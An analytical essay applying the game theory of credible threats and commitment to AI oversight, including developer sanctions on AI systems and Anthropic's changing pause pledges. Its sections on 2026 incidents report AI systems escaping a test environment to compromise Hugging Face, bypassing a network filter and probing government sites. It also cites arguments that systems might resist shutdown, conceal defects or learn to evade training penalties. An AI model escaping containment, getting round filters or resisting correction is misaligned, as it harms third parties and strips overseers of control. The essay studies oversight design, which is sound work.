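# Credible punishment under limited commitment in the oversight of AI systems

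## Threats, punishments and who oversees whom

In game theory, a threat is credible if the party making it would want to carry it out when the time came. Many threats are not credible, because punishing hurts the punisher too and the harm has already happened. A government may threaten to close any factory that pollutes a river, then find after a spill that closing the factory would put a town out of work. If the factory's owners can foresee this, the threat does little to prevent the spill.

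This problem arises in two places in the oversight of AI systems. Companies that develop AI systems set rules for what the systems may do, and can suspend or retrain a system that breaks them. Regulators and outside reviewers set rules for the companies, and some of them can impose fines or restrict sales. In both cases everyone would prefer that the punishment never happened. The theory of punishment under limited commitment is about when such a punishment can still deter, even though the punisher cannot fully commit to it in advance.

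The *overseer* is the party that sets rules for another and may punish a breach. Economists call it the "principal". The *agent* is the party that chooses whether to comply. The AI industry uses "agent" more narrowly, for a system that acts on its own with software tools. In the game-theoretic sense, a company is also an agent when a regulator oversees it.

### A game with two moves

The game tree has two decision points. The agent moves first and either complies, which ends the game, or breaches. After a breach, the overseer either punishes the agent or lets the breach pass.

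The agent likes an unpunished breach best, compliance next, and a punished breach least. The overseer likes compliance best. Suppose also that once a breach has happened, the overseer would rather not punish it, because punishing would make the overseer worse off and wouldn't undo the breach.

A *strategy* is a plan that specifies a move at every point where the player might have to choose, including points that play never reaches. So the overseer has a strategy even when the agent complies and the overseer never moves. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The overseer and the agent have two strategies each, so there are four combinations to check.

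| Agent's strategy | Overseer's strategy | Outcome | Would either switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Punish any breach | Compliance | No |
| Comply | Let any breach pass | Compliance | The agent would breach |
| Breach | Punish any breach | Punished breach | Both would |
| Breach | Let any breach pass | Unpunished breach | No |

The first and last rows are Nash equilibria. The first is strange because the agent complies to avoid a punishment that the overseer would not want to carry out. It is still an equilibrium because we evaluate the overseer's plan assuming that the agent complies, and a plan to punish breaches doesn't lower the overseer's payoff if none occur.

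We can fix this by considering the overseer's choice by itself. A *subgame* is a part of the game that starts at a point where the player about to move knows everything that has happened, and it includes everything that can follow. This tree has two subgames, the whole game and the overseer's choice after a breach. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best choice from every point of the game, including points never reached. After a breach, the overseer's best choice is not to punish. That rules out the first row and leaves the last, in which the agent breaches and is not punished.

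Moves that occur when everyone follows the equilibrium are on the path of play, and the rest are off it. An *off-path punishment* is a response to a breach that should not occur in equilibrium, and the threat of that response sustains the equilibrium. Such punishments are legitimate in theory. If we reverse one assumption, so that the overseer would rather punish than let a breach pass, the first row becomes the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. The punishment is still off the path, but the overseer would now carry it out after a breach.

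When an agent complies and the punishment goes unused, an outsider cannot tell whether the overseer would carry out the threat or whether the threat is empty and the agent has so far believed it.

Two conditions must therefore both hold. The *deterrence condition* is that the agent's expected loss from punishment exceeds its gain from the breach. The *follow-through condition* is that, after the breach, the punishment is the best response available to whoever decides on it. A harsher penalty helps meet the deterrence condition but can easily make the follow-through condition harder to meet.

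### Schelling on threats, Selten on equilibrium

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed such threats before game theory had an equilibrium concept that could classify them. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) distinguished two kinds. Some threats inform the other side of what one would do anyway, such as fighting back if attacked. Others concern an act that would never be worth performing for its own sake, before or after the other side moves. The threatener still has an incentive to bind himself to such an act, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. Schelling thought a threat could be too large only if its size made it hard to believe. His example was prison for overtime parking, which would deter drivers very well unless they found it too awful to be real.

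Reinhard Selten, a German economist, introduced the formal concept in 1965. He wanted to exclude equilibria that rely on behaviour in unreached subgames that would not be an equilibrium in those subgames. He first called the remaining equilibria "perfect". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he judged that name premature, renamed them "subgame perfect" and kept "perfect" for a stricter concept. He also pointed out that a table of strategies and payoffs is not enough to identify subgame perfection. The table above, for example, omits the order of moves. The same four rows would describe a game in which both players chose simultaneously, but that game would have no separate choice after a breach, so subgame perfection would not exclude any equilibria.

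The debt to Schelling is fairly well documented. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, notes that in 1964 Selten credited Schelling with raising important questions about how people commit to threats and promises, questions that the cooperative game theory of the time had assumed away. When Selten shared the 1994 economics prize, Mäler, in *Award ceremony speech*, described the threats Selten had excluded as "empty".

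### Commitment, and who decides after the breach

*Commitment* is the ability to bind oneself now to an act one will not want to perform later. In the tree, full commitment means that the overseer removes the branch marked "let it pass" before the agent moves, and makes sure the agent sees this. With no commitment, the overseer decides afresh after the breach whether to punish. With partial commitment, the overseer can still back out, but only at a loss to itself or only some of the time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, similarly define a commitment as a binding that makes going back either impossible or significantly disadvantageous. They warn that a commitment nobody can override will also be carried out on a false alarm.

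A commitment that looks firm may still be undone by agreement. Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. Because the buyer would lose the bet by paying more, the seller should accept $16,000. But the seller can instead offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. The equivalent in oversight is *renegotiation*, in which the parties concerned agree after a breach to replace the prescribed punishment with something they prefer.

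The *enforcer* is whoever decides, after a breach, whether the punishment happens. This is often the overseer, but a threat can be more effective when someone else decides. Schelling noted that an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more effectively than a private citizen can, because the company has a reputation to protect in later accidents. A third party with the *power to punish* can impose a punishment itself, while one with the *power to review* can only uphold, reduce or cancel a punishment that someone else has imposed.

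The analysis so far takes the game as given, but a designer can also choose the game's stages, and the moves and payments at each stage, so that the only subgame-perfect outcome is the one the designer wants. Economists call this *subgame-perfect implementation*.

### The two oversight relations

In the first relation a developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, oversees an AI system. The developer writes the rules, watches for breaches and usually decides what follows, so it is overseer and enforcer at once. It has several responses to choose from:

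- withdrawing permissions, for example access to a tool, a password or the internet;
- suspension, which stops the system from running for a time;
- retraining, which alters the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour;
- rollback to an earlier version;
- deletion.

Most of these hurt the developer as well, since it built the system in order to use or sell it.

In the second relation, a regulator or outside reviewer oversees a developer. The punishments are fines, orders (such as to stop a practice or repair a fault) and restrictions on who may buy or use a product. Either the regulator or a court may enforce them. An outside reviewer may only be able to report its findings to someone with the power to punish.

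The developer is thus both the system's overseer and the regulator's agent. Threats in these two relations can have to change different decisions, as an incident in July 2026 shows. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, an AI system escaped its test environment and compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. But *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, had reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on containment that failed. A threat to the system would have had to change what it did after it escaped, while one to OpenAI would have had to change how the company set up the test days or weeks earlier.

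DeBardeleben thinks that saying a system "went rogue" misplaces accountability, and on those facts he has a point. He also notes that legal liability affects an AI system only indirectly, through the choices of the organisation that deploys it. A credible fine for the developer may still make the developer's own threats against the system more credible, because overlooking a breach becomes more expensive.

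### What it means for an AI system to have incentives

A company has incentives in the ordinary sense because it has money to lose and employs people who can read a statute. For an AI system, "incentives" refers to two quite different mechanisms, and arguments about deterring AI systems tend to conflate them.

The first is a training signal. A developer scores the system's behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The system need not expect the penalty or know that it exists. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this mechanism but describes it in the vocabulary of law and economics, in which an offender weighs the gain from misconduct against the expected loss from being caught. A language model that can earn reward for a persuasive wrong answer plays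 the offender. A second model plays the police and audits the first at some cost. A further algorithm keeps adjusting the rewards of both to suit the human principal's values.

The second mechanism works only if the system has goals. If a system learns that a breach will lead to a consequence that hinders its goal, complying may serve that goal better. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) base their case for applying legal sanctions directly to AI systems on this reasoning, and they say explicitly that it does not require consciousness. Hammond and colleagues take a similarly modest view of goals, holding that one should ascribe them to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior.

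Only threats fit the game tree. They change which outcome follows a breach, without changing how the agent ranks the outcomes. Training instead changes the agent before the game starts, by altering that ranking or the move the agent tends to make. Retraining can correct a system by changing its parameters, regardless of how the system viewed the prospect beforehand. It can also serve as a threat, but then it can deter only a system whose current goals would be less likely to be achieved if the developer altered it.

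A threat in the second sense works only if the system represents it and believes it, at least in the sense of acting as if it were true. Schelling remarked that a threat cannot deter an adversary who is unable to comprehend it, and that the threatener must communicate both the threat and the commitment behind it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) similarly argues that deterring a powerful system outside human control presupposes that the system perceives threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour. A developer that still controls its system is better placed because it can put the threat into the system's instructions, but this ensures at most that the system represents the threat. A system that keeps no memory between sessions has no experience of earlier punishments, so it must also learn of the developer's reputation for keeping its word through training or text.

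To deter, a sanction must also fall on the system that did wrong. Arbel and colleagues point out that this is hard to ensure when AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge. They propose a legal entity, the "A-corp", that humans would own and AI systems would run. It would hold the money and computing power the systems need for their goals, so a court could punish them by taking those assets away. The proposal assumes that the systems' goals are stable enough for this loss to matter to them.

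DeBardeleben rejects the idea that punishment can deter present AI systems. He regards altering a model, restricting its tools or shutting it down as engineering control. In his view, these measures do not deter the model because it has no career or standing to protect. It can predict a consequence without having a stake in it. He adds that a system given a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects.

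Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a stake. For Arbel and colleagues, a goal that a sanction can obstruct is enough. A system in the middle of a task may have one, since ending the session after a breach would leave the task unfinished. DeBardeleben requires durable preferences about the system's own future, which he says most deployed systems lack. If he is right, the threat of ending a session could work where the threat of deletion next month would not. Whether systems respond to either threat is an empirical question, and the record of incidents is not encouraging for the threat of later deletion. *Deviant Machines* (2026) finds no evidence of classical deterrence, which requires the offender to anticipate the sanction, in the incidents it examines. It also warns that a training penalty, if it is the only sanction, may teach evasion unless the developer keeps the penalised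 signal separate from the monitored one.

### Punishing to deter and acting to prevent

A suspended system can do no further damage while the suspension lasts, whether or not it had information about the threat, and even if the concept of deterrence does not apply to it. Hammond and colleagues discuss enforced pauses and reversions to earlier strategies for groups of interacting systems whose behaviour crosses set thresholds. They cite the temporary halt in trading during the American stock market crash of May 2010, which was not imposed to deter the trading algorithms.

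The same goes for some measures against developers. DeBardeleben describes how the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both for everyone. The bar restricted Anthropic's market and must have been costly, but he presents it as a way of governing access to a dangerous capability and mentions no breach that it punished. A fine, at the other extreme, may make the developer more careful next time but does not shut down any system.

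A threatened response is more credible if it also prevents harm, because the enforcer then has a reason beyond the threat itself to carry it out after a breach. But that reason lasts only as long as the danger. Suppose a developer has announced that it will suspend an AI system for a month after any breach, and within two days it finds and closes the hole the system used. The first two days of the suspension were worth imposing for safety alone. The rest of the month serves only to keep the threat credible, so the developer will be tempted to waive it.

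## Working out whether the overseer would carry out a punishment

A developer that announces a month's suspension and then wants to waive most of it could have predicted its change of mind beforehand, and so could an AI system with a reasonable model of the developer. The calculation is short, and rough numbers are often good enough.

### The order of the test

Start at the end of the game, after a breach has happened and the enforcer has found out about it.

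1. List every response open to the enforcer, including doing nothing.
2. For each response, estimate the agent's loss *L*, the enforcer's benefit *b* from acting now, and the enforcer's cost *c*.
3. Treat the harm already done as sunk and leave it out of *b*.
4. Find the response with the highest *b* − *c*. This is the enforcer's best response, and the only one the agent should expect.
5. Check whether that response deters. It does if *pL* > *g*, where *p* is the chance that the enforcer detects the breach and *g* is the agent's gain from it.

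Step 4 is the follow-through condition and step 5 is the deterrence condition. The agent's amounts can be in different units from the enforcer's, because the test never compares *L* with *c*. For a company, the unit can be money. For an AI system, *L* and *g* can only measure how far an outcome hinders or helps its goals, and any estimate will be crude.

The order matters because a designer who starts with deterrence will choose a response with a large *L* and then tend to assume that somebody would carry it out.

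Most of *b* is the further harm that the response prevents. The cost *c* includes lost output, staff time and customer complaints. For a regulator, it includes litigation and the public's loss of a useful product. *L* is how much worse off the agent is if it suffers the response than if it gets away with the breach. If the response also takes back what the agent gained from the breach, *L* includes that loss.

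Harm already done is left out of the calculation, even when it was serious. Suppose the breach leaked customers' data and cost the developer 20. The developer has lost that 20 whether it suspends the system, withdraws a permission or does nothing, so the loss gives it no reason to prefer one response to another. The leak may still raise *b* by providing new evidence that the system could leak data again, since preventing another leak is a benefit of acting now.

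### A worked example

A developer oversees an AI system that would gain *g* = 4 from a breach, and the developer detects each breach with probability *p* = 0.9. After a breach, the developer can suspend the system, withdraw some of its permissions, or leave the breach unpunished.

| Response | *L* | *b* | *c* | *b* − *c* | *pL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let it pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withdraw some permissions | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 |
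| Suspend | 10 | 5 | 8 | −3 | 9 |

Suspension would be enough to deter a breach, since the system's expected loss of 9 is more than twice its gain of 4. But after a breach, suspending the system would leave the developer 3 worse off than doing nothing, while withdrawing permissions would leave the developer 1 better off, so the developer would withdraw permissions. The system still complies, because its expected loss is then 4.5, which is more than the gain. Announcing a suspension makes no difference, because a system that knows these numbers expects to lose permissions whatever the developer has announced.

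The table also applies to a regulator overseeing a developer. Suspension becomes an order to take a product off the market, and the milder response becomes a ban on selling it to certain customers.

The milder threat deters only narrowly, because it requires *p* to be above 4/5. If detection fell to 75 per cent, the expected loss would be 3.75 and the system would breach. Suspension would deter at any detection rate above 40 per cent, but the developer would not carry it out. An overseer that can credibly threaten only mild punishments therefore depends heavily on its monitoring. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because compliance no longer avoids the whole penalty. If the developer mistakenly punishes a compliant system with probability *q*, the deterrence condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*L* > *g*. With *q* = 0.1, the left side for the milder threat is exactly 4, so it no longer deters.

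To make suspension credible, the developer would have to reduce its cost from 8 to below 4. At a cost of 4.5, suspension would be better than doing nothing but still worse than withdrawing permissions. The follow-through condition requires a punishment to be better for the overseer than every alternative, and when a punishment fails this condition, the better option is often a milder punishment.

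That is also why the list in step 1 has to be complete. Suppose the developer could also issue a warning, with *L* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 0.5. The warning is worth 1.5 to the developer, more than withdrawing permissions, so it becomes the best response. The system's expected loss is then only 0.9, and it breaches. The system would also breach if selective withdrawal of permissions were unavailable and the developer could only suspend it or do nothing, because the developer would do nothing. Adding a milder response can therefore create or remove deterrence, depending on how mild the response is.

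Nobody will know these amounts exactly, so we should try a range of values. If the benefit of suspension is between 4 and 6 and its cost between 6 and 10, the developer at best breaks even, and we can be fairly confident that it would not suspend. If the benefit of withdrawing permissions is between 2 and 4 and its cost between 1 and 3, the net benefit runs from −1 to 3, so we can be much less confident that the developer would carry out this milder threat.

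### Errors that make a threat look credible

Future deterrence belongs in *b* only if the game repeats and later agents observe what happened. Even then, its value depends on what those agents learn and on whether the enforcer will still want to punish them. Suppose the developer values the deterrent effect of suspending this system at 5. Adding that raises *b* to 10, so suspension now seems to yield 2 and to be the best response. But if the game is played only once, there are no later agents to deter. If it repeats, a designer who adds a number without working out whether the enforcer would punish later agents has assumed the credibility that the test is supposed to establish.

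Designers also use the wrong party's *b* and *c*. A safety team may write the rule while an executive responsible for revenue decides what happens after a breach, in which case the executive's *b* and *c* are the relevant ones. Similarly, if a court has to approve a penalty, a regulator's enthusiasm for it is weak evidence that it will be imposed.

Publishing a policy changes the numbers in the table only if the enforcer would lose something by departing from it. It might lose its customers' trust, or be fined if a statute requires the company to follow its own policy. Call this loss *k*. In the example, a developer that has promised suspension would lose *k* if it let the breach pass or only withdrew permissions. Those responses are then worth −*k* and 1 − *k*, while suspension is still worth −3, so the promise makes suspension the best response only if *k* is greater than 4. Judging whether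 a published policy is a commitment therefore requires estimating how much the enforcer would lose by ignoring or rewriting it.

### When the punishment is ending an AI system's work

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt examines how far the usual remedies for a disobedient human agent carry over to AI systems that act for a user. The most obvious remedy is termination. Kolt points out that this may be costly or impractical in a high-stakes setting, where stopping the system would cause significant economic losses. It may also fail if the system can resist being shut down.

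A large economic loss increases *c*. Effective resistance makes termination impossible or increases *c* greatly. But high stakes also increase *b*. If a system that handles a bank's payments starts to misdirect them, the bank has a strong reason to stop it despite the disruption. The threat of termination is weakest when the breach is minor and the overseer depends heavily on the system, as when the same system opens some files without permission but otherwise works well.

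Kolt has doubts about *L* similar to DeBardeleben's. AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, and building in such values could give them a reason to resist shutdown. Kolt adds that a system that values its own resources may have conflicts of interest with its user. In the test, building in these values raises *L* but can also raise *g* and *c*, so the developer might end up with a weaker threat than before.

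Many failures involve no choice. Kolt gives the example of a customer-service system that misinforms people about a company's policies because it has met an unfamiliar situation. Such a system lacks competence, so comparing *pL* with *g* is irrelevant. The developer can still withdraw it from use, but the only justification for doing so is *b* − *c*.

He expects monitoring to be costly as well, because AI agents may work at superhuman speed and scale, and their actions can be hard to evaluate even when someone sees them. This is a serious difficulty for a developer like the one in the worked example, which needs to detect more than four breaches in five.

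### Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

Developers have also made threats against themselves by pledging to stop training or releasing models if their safety measures fall behind. These pledges belong to the second oversight relation because they are addressed to governments and members of the public who want to control what a developer does. But nobody outside the company can impose the pause. The developer is both the agent and the enforcer, so the condition that matters is follow-through, which requires that pausing be the developer's best choice when the trigger is met. In this case, *b* is the value the developer places on removing the risk, and *c* is the revenue and competitive position it loses by pausing.

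Anthropic (2023) made such a pledge in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The policy defined ascending AI Safety Levels, which matched dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they would require. Anthropic committed to pause scaling (making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms) or delay new models whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the corresponding level. Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies.

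Some of the 2023 provisions would have made a pause easier to afford. Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support one, and its partners would keep access to existing models during a pause, which would presumably bring in some revenue. Anthropic also ruled out an obvious excuse, writing in a footnote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk would not make it acceptable for its own to do so.

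But Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company. If a test triggered a pause and Anthropic then concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume. Anthropic also envisaged substantially loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

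When Anthropic first revised the policy in October 2024, it reported several instances from the first year in which it had not met the letter of the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, for example, and some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal. It also extended the testing interval to six months, which it said would avoid rushed work. These were small lapses, and the company disclosed them itself. Still, it responded to a missed deadline by allowing more time, and an enforcer that can rewrite its own rules will often find that easier than imposing a penalty.

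By version 2.2, in May 2025, the policy contained a graded list of responses. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would first look for interim measures, such as blocking some answers or substituting a less capable model in one subject area. Among measures that were safe enough, it would choose those that changed customers' experience least. If none were, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its parameters. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as one whose security was not yet adequate. Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions only rarely. This policy fits the test quite well, because the company had described the least disruptive adequate response and said it would choose it.

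A footnote in version 2.2 changed the 2023 position on competitors. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its contribution to the total risk would then be small. It would publicly acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. In effect, Anthropic admitted that *b* falls when competitors carry on.

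### Why Anthropic changed the pledge

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the unconditional pledge with conditional ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, called the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

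Anthropic (2026) began its explanation with the trigger, saying that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The threshold for automating AI research was also hard to judge. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

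A pledge to pause is weaker when its trigger is ambiguous and the party that must declare the trigger met would also bear the losses from pausing, since that party can avoid them by interpreting the evidence in its own favor. Anthropic says that in doubtful cases it has instead adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution, as it did in May 2025 with the safeguards for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. But it also says those safeguards placed a reasonable burden on its operations, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would do in a doubtful case where the safeguards were too burdensome to adopt.

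Anthropic also wrote that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. A pause until such safeguards were ready might have no foreseeable end. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would by then require similar measures of everyone, but it described the political climate as anti-regulatory. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

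Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, July version) states the argument about competitors most fully. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. If that is right, *b* could be negative, and pausing would fail the follow-through condition even for a company that cared only about safety. The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its models. Anthropic says the situation has not yet arisen, so it changed the policy before any competitor had forced the choice.

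### Whether the pledge had ever been binding

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal capacity. The employee wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but that readers had nonetheless got the impression that it was binding itself. The first version plainly allowed Anthropic to revise the policy. The claim about the warning is harder to reconcile with the 2023 emergency clause, which concerned a reckless bad actor and an imminent catastrophe. That clause would hardly have applied to ordinary commercial rivals that declined to adopt similar commitments. The warning in version 2.2 was much broader.

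On the discussion forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move to a conditional policy "massive" and thought the original had clearly been presented as unconditional. That seems a fair reading of the 2023 text, which puts the commitment to pause in bold and the procedure for changing it several pages later.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would instead rely on arguments it found reasonable. He thought the company should not have made the commitment, but that breaking it openly showed more integrity than breaking it silently later would have. He found a quiet change just before a release especially objectionable. An open revision also lets outsiders update their estimates before they depend on the promise, whereas after a silent breach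 they may keep relying on it.

Others said they had never believed the policy. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of the essay discussed a remark attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the faintest credence in it. They argued about how much evidence there was that he had held this view beforehand, and one raised the possibility of hindsight bias and selective memory. Anyone who wants to show skill at judging threats should write down their estimates before the outcomes are known.

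If Anthropic's account is accurate, the pledge had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says the policy led it to build stronger filters against misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The company's own testimony is the only evidence for the internal effect, but the claim is plausible, because staff who believe a launch depends on a safeguard will work on the safeguard. They can believe this even if the company would have abandoned the rule once it became expensive.

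### The conditional pledges that remain

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate its research staff's work or dramatically accelerate AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. It will then delay until it matches their precautions.

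These promises are easier to believe than the one they replaced, because Anthropic has limited them to the circumstances in which it would be most willing to keep them. A company with a long lead loses less by waiting, so *c* is lower. When competitors are also being careful, the company's restraint reduces the total risk more, so *b* is higher.

The weakness is deciding whether those circumstances exist. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know this and will have to use its judgement. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision about risk and any resulting plans. During a pause, they would also have to decide whether the company still had its lead, and they would be under pressure because the pause was reducing it. Outside reviewers may eventually provide a check, but under the current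 policy they comment on Anthropic's risk reports and cannot order a delay.

In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Anyone estimating whether it will pause still has to work out when it would want to.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work within months of the change. They were guarding against dangers from their own systems, so these measures belong to the first oversight relation, but outsiders have looked to them for evidence of how far the companies can restrain themselves.

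OpenAI suspended some training after its systems broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the two-week suspension covered the reinforcement learning, or training by reward and penalty, meant to prepare the company's latest models for use. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned run of such training stayed on hold until 28 August.

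We can infer from a voluntary pause that the company preferred it, at that time and for that length, to the alternatives it was considering, but it is harder to infer that the company would carry out a threat. In August, OpenAI had just learned that its containment could fail and that its systems would attack a real company when it did. Continuing risked another attack, so *b* was large even without a promise or threat. The pause resembles the first two days of the month-long suspension, when the developer is still looking for the hole, and we can infer little from it about the four weeks after that.

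Anthropic's case shows more clearly that a developer may pause without a pledge to do so. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It did this half a year after giving up the unconditional pledge. A pause by a developer that did promise to pause therefore need not show that the promise had any influence.

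These pauses are weak evidence against Anthropic's argument from February that a single company would lose too much by stopping while its competitors continue. They show that a company can bear to stop some of its work for a few weeks, but the argument was about waiting for safeguards that might take years or need a government's help. The losses from a pause probably grow faster than its length, as customers leave and competitors release better models.

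OpenAI took a broader step in September. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that an agent in a training run got past a network filter on the 20th and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, attributed the pause instead to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. It reported that OpenAI would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

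This pause had no fixed end, which makes it a greater sacrifice than the one in August and so somewhat stronger evidence of how much OpenAI will give up. But OpenAI also decides when it is confident enough to resume, so it can end such a pause whenever the sacrifice becomes too great, without breaking its word.

The September incident may show that OpenAI's fixes were incomplete. It doesn't test whether pauses deter AI systems, because there is no sign that the systems had information about the August pause.

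The most expensive measure may have been the decision not to release a finished product. Reuters (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The lost sales could be large. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product, and customers whose systems it damaged might sue or leave, so a company that cared about safety only because of its own liability could have made the same decision.

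These cases are a biased sample. Companies announce the pauses they make, and journalists find some others, but when executives consider a pause and decide against it, the public usually doesn't find out. If OpenAI had paused three times and declined to pause ten times, the public record would look roughly as it does now. A more informative case would be a developer that fixed the trigger and length of a pause in advance, repaired the fault early, and stayed paused for the rest of the term while its competitors kept working.

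## Setting up reports and challenges backed by fines

A trigger fixed in advance restrains a developer only if someone can establish when its conditions are met. Under its 2023 pledge, Anthropic made that judgement itself and would also have borne the losses from pausing. Economists have studied a way to avoid leaving such judgements to one party. One party reports the facts, and a second party that also knows them may challenge the report. The designer sets fines and payments so that the second party gains by challenging a false report and loses by challenging a true one. This gives the second party a selfish reason, which many overseers lack, to start the punishment after a breach.

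### Facts that a court cannot check

In *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Moore and Repullo (1988) begin with facts that the parties can observe but outsiders cannot verify. In one of their examples, two trading firms both know the supplier's costs and the demand for the final product. A court does not, so the firms cannot sign an enforceable contract that makes the price depend on those facts. But the court can enforce a procedure, because it can see who announced what and who paid.

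In both oversight relations, two parties may know something that the overseer cannot confirm. A developer and an outside tester may know that a model is better at hacking than its published scores indicate, but the regulator cannot verify this. Two AI systems working on the same code may know about a shortcut that one of them took, but their developer has only their reports to go on.

An obvious procedure is to ask both parties and punish both if their answers differ. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium, because neither party wants to disagree alone, but so is any lie that both tell. Moore and Repullo wanted a procedure whose only equilibrium gives the right outcome, and found they could usually get one by dividing the game into stages.

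### A buyer, a seller and a fine of 9

Suppose a seller has a good that is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer. Both know the value, but no court does. The seller has no other use for the good, and the parties want the buyer to pay exactly what it is worth. This example is a variant of one in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012), which takes it from the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore. The example has three stages.

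1. The buyer reports a value. If the report is 14, the buyer pays 14 for the good and the game ends.
2. If the report is 10, the seller can accept it and sell at 10, or challenge it.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good at 12. If the buyer accepts this offer, the third party passes the fine on to the seller. If the buyer refuses, there is no sale and the seller pays the third party 9 as well.

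The table gives each party's total gain or loss.

| Report and what follows | Buyer, if worth 14 | Buyer, if worth 10 | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | −4 | 14 |
| 10, no challenge | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 10, challenge, buyer accepts | −7 | −11 | 21 |
| 10, challenge, buyer refuses | −9 | −9 | −9 |

We solve the game from the end. Suppose first that the good is worth 14 and the buyer has reported 10. After a challenge, the buyer has lost the fine whatever happens next. Buying the good at 12 then gains the buyer 2, so the buyer accepts. The seller foresees this and challenges, because the seller then receives 21 instead of 10. The buyer foresees the challenge and reports 14, because lying would lose 7 and telling the truth gives 0.

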